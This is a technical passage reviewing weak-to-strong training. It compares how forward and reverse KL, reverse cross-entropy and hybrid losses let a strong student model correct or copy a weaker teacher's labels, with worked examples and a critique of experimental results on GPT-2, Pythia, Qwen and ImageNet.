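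Their main result is that a correction with a guaranteed improvement exists if and only if the two models are not mutually calibrated. To find it, they consider all success rates compatible with a calibrated reference, which in the example are all pairs that average 0.5. They choose the pair closest to the primary's predictions under the Bregman divergence for the chosen loss. The result is 0.2 and 0.8 for squared error, and about 0.18 and 0.82 for log loss.

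This is the projection argument with the roles changed. The primary replaces the teacher, the set of compatible rates replaces the student class, and the true success rates are the target. The set is convex, and it contains the target if the reference is calibrated, so calibration replaces realizability as the assumption. The Pythagorean inequality then guarantees that the loss falls by at least the divergence between the old and new predictions. In the example, this minimum reduction is 0.01 for squared error and 0.034 for log loss, whatever the true success rates of the two halves are.

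The guarantee concerns the loss, and ECE need not fall when the loss does. It did fall in experiments by Kong and colleagues, who used the base versions of three families of language models with 8 billion parameters to correct the instruction-tuned versions, which tend to be more accurate but overconfident. The correction reduced ECE by more than 40% on common multiple-choice benchmarks and preserved accuracy.

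The method has two limits in weak-to-strong training. First, it needs a calibrated reference, and nobody can confirm calibration without some labels. Kong and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens as the reference's calibration error grows, though in their experiments it was enough for the reference to be better calibrated than the primary. Second, the method can only remove contradictions. If the primary had predicted 0.3 and 0.7 in the example, both models could be calibrated, so the method would change nothing even if the true success rate were 0.5 in both halves. A student fitted by forward KL with an intercept already matches its teacher's average probability, so a correction that compares only averages would not change it. Any further improvement has to come from inputs on which the teacher's predictions vary.

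## When the student overrides the teacher's errors

A student with better calibration than its teacher may still repeat all of the teacher's wrong answers. Whether it departs from them depends on which errors its model class can reproduce and on how the training loss averages the labels when the student cannot fit them all.

Squared loss with an unrestricted linear head gives the clearest picture. Write the teacher as the target plus an error, $w=g+e$, and let $P$ be the projection onto the student's class. If the class contains the target, the projection leaves $g$ alone, so

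$$s=g+Pe.$$

The student keeps the part of the teacher's error that its features can express and drops the rest. The gain is the mean square of the part it drops.

Errors without any pattern mostly fall into the dropped part. If they are independent from input to input, a head with 1,000 weights fitted to 4,000 labels keeps on average a quarter of their variance on those inputs, and with 40,000 labels it would keep a fortieth. Systematic errors don't shrink this way. If the teacher favours longer replies and the student's representation encodes length, more labels only teach the student that preference more exactly. (Teacher ensembles remove errors that differ between teachers, but not the ones they share.)

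A logistic head behaves similarly. After forward KL training, the minimum satisfies $\mathbb{E}_x[(s-w)h]=0$ for every feature $h$ in the representation. Subtracting the target from both models gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x[(s-g)h]=\mathbb{E}_x[(w-g)h].$$

With forward KL training, the student's error in probability has the same average product with each feature as the teacher's error. Reverse KL training imposes a similar balance, but on errors in log-odds. An error in probability is at most 1, but an error in log-odds can be arbitrarily large, so the difference between the two losses matters most when the teacher is confident and wrong.

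### One overconfident label

Return to the student that must give one probability on two equally likely inputs, with a target of 0.7 on both. This time the teacher predicts 0.999 and 0.6. Each loss averages these two labels in its own way:

| Model | What the loss averages | Prediction | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | | 0.999 and 0.6 | 0.742 |
| Student, forward KL | probabilities | 0.800 | 0.028 |
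| Student, squared Hellinger | square roots of probabilities | 0.877 | 0.110 |
| Student, reverse KL | log-odds | 0.975 | 0.511 |

The reverse KL guarantee holds here, since the reverse student's gain and its misfit, $\mathrm{KL}(s\Vert w)$, are both 0.230. Forward KL guarantees only that the student will be no worse than the teacher, yet the forward student's gain is 0.714. If the teacher predicted 0.99999 instead of 0.999, the forward student would still predict 0.800, but the reverse student would move to 0.997.

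In this example the teacher overstates a correct answer, but a confident wrong answer can do more damage. Suppose there are ten equally likely inputs, "yes" is the right answer to all of them, and the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 on nine and 0.01 on the tenth. A constant student trained with forward KL gives "yes" a probability of 0.541 and is right on all ten. With reverse KL the probability is 0.476 and the student is wrong on all ten, because the one confident wrong label outweighs the nine less confident correct ones. Reverse cross-entropy would push the student's probability of "yes" to 0.

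If the right answer is instead "no" on every input, the students don't change, because the teacher's labels are the same. But the reverse student is now always right and the forward student always wrong. Which loss does better therefore depends on whether the teacher's confident answers are its correct ones.

When a student starts at probability 0.5, the forward KL gradient on its log-odds is about five times as large for a label of 0.999 as for a label of 0.6. Under reverse KL or reverse cross-entropy, it is 17 times as large.

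### Does reverse KL ignore unreliable labels?

Yao and colleagues recommend reverse KL because it should protect the student from the teacher's noise. They start from ordinary distillation, in which a large model teaches a small one. For a picture of a cat, a good teacher gives "tiger" more probability than "dog", and forward KL makes the student learn that resemblance too. But a weak teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes may be noise, which forward KL also makes the student learn. Reverse KL penalizes the student heavily for putting probability where the teacher puts almost none, but only slightly for leaving out something the teacher considers possible. A single bell curve fitted by reverse KL to a distribution with two peaks therefore settles on one peak, while forward KL stretches the curve over both.

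The argument fits problems with many classes. The experiments of Yao and colleagues have only two, so the probability of the wrong class is one minus that of the right class and contains no separate noise to ignore. Reverse KL can instead ignore whole inputs on which the teacher is uncertain, as it nearly did in the earlier logistic example with an undecided teacher. This filters out unreliable labels only if they are also the uncertain ones. If the teacher is unreliable but confident, reverse KL gives its errors more influence.

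Yao and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write in their limitations section that the analysis assumes fairly reliable teachers and that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise, and in their ethics statement that it may also amplify a teacher's biases.

### Reverse losses on GPT-2 and Pythia

They compared the four losses on the harmlessness and helpfulness data described earlier, again with 4,000 examples each for the teacher, the student and testing. Four sizes of GPT-2 gave six teacher-student pairs, or 12 settings across the two datasets. Four sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, gave another 12. They trained every model for a single epoch to limit overfitting and repeated every run with three random seeds.

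| Models | Comparison | Settings won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Reverse KL more accurate than forward KL | 12 of 12 |
| GPT-2 | Reverse cross-entropy at least as accurate as cross-entropy | 10 of 12 |
| Pythia | Reverse losses more accurate than forward losses | 7 of 12 |

If the two directions were equally good, 12 wins out of 12 would happen about once in 4,000 tries. The settings share teachers and test questions, so they are not independent, but luck is still an unlikely explanation for the GPT-2 result. Seven wins out of 12 is about what chance would produce.

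Yao and colleagues suggest that Pythia teachers are better and put less noise on the wrong class, which leaves less for reverse losses to fix. With two classes, less noise on the wrong class just means better labels, and the explanation is plausible in that form. But it also means that the advantage of reverse losses depends on the kind of errors a teacher makes, which a supervisor can't inspect without correct labels.

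In 10 of 12 settings for each family, students trained with reverse losses matched or beat their teachers. Yao and colleagues read this as support for their theorems, but the support is loose because the theorems concern test loss, not accuracy, and the first does not address whether forward KL does worse.

### Labels that barely lean one way

Xu and colleagues make a narrower case, for reverse cross-entropy when the teacher is unsure. Their test shrinks every label toward one half,

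$$\hat w=\tfrac12+\alpha\big(w-\tfrac12\big).$$

With $\alpha=1$ the labels are unchanged, and with $\alpha=0.001$ they all lie between 0.4995 and 0.5005, but the teacher's preferred answer never changes. According to Proposition 2 of the paper, for two classes, a student that minimizes reverse cross-entropy on the shrunken labels also minimizes it on the original ones.

The claim is true for a student that can predict anything, since it becomes certain of the teacher's preferred answer either way. It is also true if all labels are equally confident, because shrinking then multiplies every input's weight in the loss by the same factor. The proof relies on this second condition, as it takes each label to be almost certain. It fails for a restricted student whose teacher is more confident on some inputs than others. In the example with ten inputs, the constant student that minimizes reverse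 cross-entropy chooses "no". With $\alpha=0.5$ the labels become 0.55 and 0.255, the average log-odds turn positive, and the student chooses "yes". (The case $\alpha=0$ must also be left out, because every student then has the same loss.)

Shrinking the labels helps in that example for a general reason. For small $\alpha$, the log-odds of a shrunken label are close to $4\alpha(w-\tfrac12)$, so a label that was 0.999 counts about five times as much as one that was 0.6, instead of 17 times. This reduces the relative influence of confident errors.

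Xu and colleagues found that accuracy under reverse cross-entropy stayed high even at $\alpha=0.001$, while accuracy under ordinary cross-entropy fell rapidly as $\alpha$ shrank. This held for GPT-2 models on four datasets and for Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters on the harmlessness data. Accuracy also fell much less under reverse cross-entropy than under either direction of KL, although reverse cross-entropy differs from reverse KL only by the student's entropy.

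The difference comes from the gradients. When the student predicts one half, cross-entropy and reverse cross-entropy push its log-odds with almost the same force, $\alpha(w-\tfrac12)$. Under cross-entropy and both KL losses, the push reverses once the student passes the label, which at $\alpha=0.001$ is at most 0.0005 from one half. If the student's untrained head starts with scattered predictions, training with these losses mostly flattens them toward one half, and the faint signal about which side is right gets lost. Reverse cross-entropy keeps pushing the same way however far the student has gone. Measurements on GPT-2 agree with this account. Reverse cross-entropy gave smaller gradients, but their directions were more consistent from batch to batch, and the weights ended up farther from where they began.

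This is robustness to low-confidence labels, not to wrong ones. Shrinking preserves every answer the teacher gives, including its mistakes, so a student that uses only the teacher's top answers will learn all of those mistakes if its function class can represent them.

### Losses that combine both directions

Confidence-adaptive cross-entropy (CACE), which Xu and colleagues propose, is one of two losses that try to keep the benefit of reverse cross-entropy on low-confidence labels without its weakness on confident ones. It uses reverse cross-entropy on the 5 to 30% of inputs where the teacher's confidence, $|w-\tfrac12|$, is lowest, and ordinary cross-entropy on the rest. This limits how strongly the teacher's confident mistakes pull on the student. However, a student free to predict anything becomes completely certain on exactly the inputs where the teacher is least sure.

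Symmetric cross-entropy (SL), an older loss for noisy labels, adds the two together:

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(s,w)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{CE}(w,s).$$

With equal weights, a student that can make any prediction outputs about 0.60 when the teacher's label is 0.55, and about 0.97 when the label is 0.9. The student is more confident than the teacher in both cases, but not certain.

The auxiliary confidence loss (AUX) of Burns and colleagues works differently, by rewarding the student for trusting its own answers. With $\hat s$ for the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1, the loss is

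$$(1-a)\,\mathrm{CE}(w,s)+a\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat s,s).$$

Cross-entropy is linear in its first argument, so this is the same as training on a blended label, $(1-a)w+a\hat s$. Suppose the student currently says "yes". The blended label stays on the "yes" side as long as

$$w>\frac{\tfrac12-a}{1-a}.$$

With $a=0.2$, the student can keep answering "yes" if the teacher gives "yes" a probability above 0.375. With $a=0.5$, no teacher can change its "yes" to "no". This is the most direct way to let a student override its teacher, but it reinforces the student's wrong answers as much as its right ones. To reduce this risk, the rounding threshold adjusts so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which keeps the student from drifting into giving one answer to everything. The weight $a$ also normally rises during training, so that the student first learns from the teacher.

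Yao and colleagues tried the loss with GPT-2 models on the harmlessness data, using $a=0.2$ because their batches were small. It improved accuracy slightly, and replacing its first term with reverse cross-entropy improved accuracy further, consistently across the model pairs. Xu and colleagues report a less favorable result for the original loss.

### Full fine-tuning up to 14 billion parameters

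In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues trained all the weights of each student, with students as large as Qwen-14B. These are the test accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | Teacher → student | CE | Reverse CE | AUX | CACE | SL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-2 → Medium | 93.05 | 93.00 | 92.81 | 93.44 | 93.32 |
| | GPT-2 → Large | 93.88 | 94.55 | 94.51 | 94.78 | 94.63 |
| | Medium → Large | 95.47 | 95.40 | 95.40 | 95.62 | 95.58 |
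| | Qwen-1.8B → 7B | 96.45 | 95.93 | 96.40 | 96.75 | 96.50 |
| | Qwen-1.8B → 14B | 96.03 | 94.93 | 95.65 | 96.08 | 95.70 |
| | Qwen-7B → 14B | 96.48 | 95.75 | 96.13 | 96.58 | 96.13 |
| Helpfulness | GPT-2 → Medium | 66.15 | 66.44 | 66.21 | 66.18 | 66.65 |
| | GPT-2 → Large | 67.69 | 67.97 | 67.73 | 67.82 | 67.97 |
| | Medium → Large | 67.93 | 68.13 | 68.08 | 68.11 | 68.53 |
| | Qwen-1.8B → 7B | 68.45 | 69.08 | 68.80 | 69.20 | 69.25 |
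| | Qwen-1.8B → 14B | 66.03 | 67.45 | 67.73 | 69.20 | 68.65 |
| | Qwen-7B → 14B | 67.90 | 69.13 | 69.20 | 69.78 | 70.85 |

On harmlessness, plain cross-entropy beats reverse cross-entropy in five of six settings, and by more with the Qwen models (0.5 to 1.1 points) than with GPT-2. On helpfulness, reverse cross-entropy does better in all six. This difference would make sense if reverse cross-entropy helps mainly when teachers are unsure. Helpfulness labels are hard to predict, so low confidence is warranted. On harmlessness, the teachers are usually right, and their degree of confidence probably contains information that reverse cross-entropy discards.

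AUX follows the same pattern, beating cross-entropy in all six helpfulness settings and one of the six harmlessness settings. CACE beats cross-entropy in all 12 settings and SL in 10.

The table shows no spread between seeds, so we have to estimate whether these differences are larger than chance. With 4,000 test questions, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 0.3 points for an accuracy of 96% and 0.7 for one of 68%. Two students tested on the same questions share much of that error. If they differ in correctness on 5% of the questions, the standard error of the gap between them is about 0.35 points, and if they differ on 10%, it is 0.5. Reverse cross-entropy's largest loss (1.10) and largest win (1.42) are around three times these standard errors of the gap, which don't include variation from training. Most of the GPT-2 gaps are much smaller than these standard errors.

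The Qwen rows may be noisier than the paper suggests. Its appendix says that experiments used at least three seeds, but these rows look like single runs. All 30 accuracies match, after rounding, a whole number of correct answers out of 4,000, and an average over three runs would do so only about half the time. The largest gain in the table, 3.17 points for CACE, is also partly due to a poor result for cross-entropy. Its 14-billion-parameter student did 2.4 points worse than the 7-billion-parameter student of the same teacher.

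Xu and colleagues also gave the hybrid losses an advantage by reporting the best result over several settings for CACE (four), SL (five) and AUX (six), and they describe no separate validation set for choosing among them. Cross-entropy and reverse cross-entropy have no such settings. When four settings are equally good, the best result is on average about one standard deviation above their mean. CACE's median lead over cross-entropy is 0.24 points, which selection alone could explain if accuracies vary by a quarter of a point from run to run. The leads of one to three points on helpfulness with Qwen-14B are harder to explain that way.

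The paper's description of AUX may also contain an error. In its formula, the weight that grows from zero during training multiplies the teacher's term, so the student would begin by learning only from its own untrained answers. If the code does the same, AUX was at a disadvantage.

On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the differences are far beyond noise:

| Teacher → student | CE | Reverse CE | AUX | CACE | SL |
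|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → ResNet-50 | 61.70 | 44.67 | 61.69 | 61.70 | 61.72 |
| AlexNet → ViT-B/8 | 66.68 | 54.63 | 68.06 | 70.03 | 68.42 |

Reverse cross-entropy loses 17 and 12 points. One likely cause is slow learning. Its gradient for each class is multiplied by the probability the student currently gives that class, and an untrained student gives each of 1,000 classes about 0.001. The cross-entropy gradient has no such factor. This weakness doesn't show up in two-class problems because an untrained student starts near 0.5.

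### Flipped labels and other divergences

Adding label noise is another way to test which loss lets a student resist errors. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* compares cross-entropy with six f-divergences on the same two datasets, again training all GPT-2 weights for one epoch. The paper replaces the label $w$ with $1-w$ in a fraction of the training set, which it varies between zero and half.

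On clean labels, most of the losses performed about equally, though reverse KL and Jeffreys divergence (the sum of both directions of KL) were somewhat more likely to beat cross-entropy. With 10 to 40% of labels flipped, cross-entropy lost accuracy significantly, and squared Hellinger distance held up best, sometimes beating the runner-up by as much as 3 points. The paper suggests that Hellinger distance has a weaker tendency than other f-divergences to settle on a single peak, which would make it less sensitive to incorrect predictions. It adds that Hellinger distance is bounded, so outliers affect it less than they affect cross-entropy, which is unbounded. The constant student partly fits the first explanation, since its Hellinger prediction, 0.877, lies between its forward and reverse KL predictions. But by that reasoning forward KL, which spreads over all the peaks, should be even more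 robust, and in the experiments it was not.

Random flips don't reproduce the dangerous case in the ten-input example, where one confident error is averaged with nine hesitant correct labels. Flipped labels are exactly as confident as the rest, and at flip rates below 50% they are in the minority, so the average favors the correct answer under either direction of KL. Random flips are also unrelated to the content of an input, whereas real teachers' mistakes have causes that a student can learn.

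With 50% of the labels flipped, the labels contain no information on average, and a student should score about 50%. Scores were between 47.6 and 59.7% on helpfulness, but between 26.4 and 44.9% on harmlessness, all below chance. The most likely reason is that all the runs shared one random choice of flips, which happened to favour the wrong answers slightly, and that the students picked up this faint signal because harmlessness is easy for them to recognize. Reverse KL scored below cross-entropy in five of the six harmlessness settings, by as much as 10 points, which fits the warning about extreme noise in the paper that proposed it.

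The paper reports that two other losses, Pearson $\chi^2$ and Jensen–Shannon divergence, consistently beat cross-entropy by at least a point at this noise level. But in its results each is ahead in 10 of 12 settings, and several of the leads are under a point. On harmlessness, where the signal pointed the wrong way, a higher score may only mean the student learned less from it.

Forward KL and cross-entropy have identical gradients, so their accuracies in the same results should be equal. They differ by up to 0.28 points, which gives a rough measure of noise. Many of the gaps between losses in Xu and colleagues' table are about that size.

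Adding the auxiliary confidence term shrank Hellinger's advantage, but reverse KL and Jeffreys divergence kept a slight lead over cross-entropy in most settings. The paper includes a theorem that, with this term, training on one f-divergence is equivalent to training on another if a suitable function transforms the confidence term. That function accounts for the entire difference between the two losses, so the theorem does not imply that they produce the same student when the confidence term stays fixed.

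### From frozen heads to full fine-tuning

The projection theorems describe a student that trains only its head and reaches the exact minimum. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues and in the f-divergence comparison, every weight could change. A large network trained that way can usually fit all 4,000 labels, including the mistakes, so its function class rules out almost no errors, and training to the minimum would produce a student that copies its teacher on the training inputs. These students improve because training stops after one or two epochs, before they have learned the teacher's mistakes, and because pretraining makes the right pattern easier to learn than the mistakes. The projection theorems include neither early stopping nor this effect of pretraining.

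The three-point identity holds for any models, so even after full fine-tuning one could measure on a labeled test set how far gain exceeds or falls short of misfit. None of these loss comparisons did so, since they report accuracy. The head-only analysis should also hold approximately if fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, because the network's log-odds then change almost linearly with the weights and the student's class is nearly convex in logits. The guarantee for forward KL on such classes would then apply, but only to a student trained close to the minimum and only to its reverse risk, which is infinite when each question has one correct answer.

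The linear approximation is also least likely to hold for reverse cross-entropy, which moved the weights farthest from their starting point. Reverse cross-entropy had the most striking results under faint labels, but the frozen-head theory probably describes it worst. The case for using it therefore rests on experiments, in which the largest student had 14 billion parameters.
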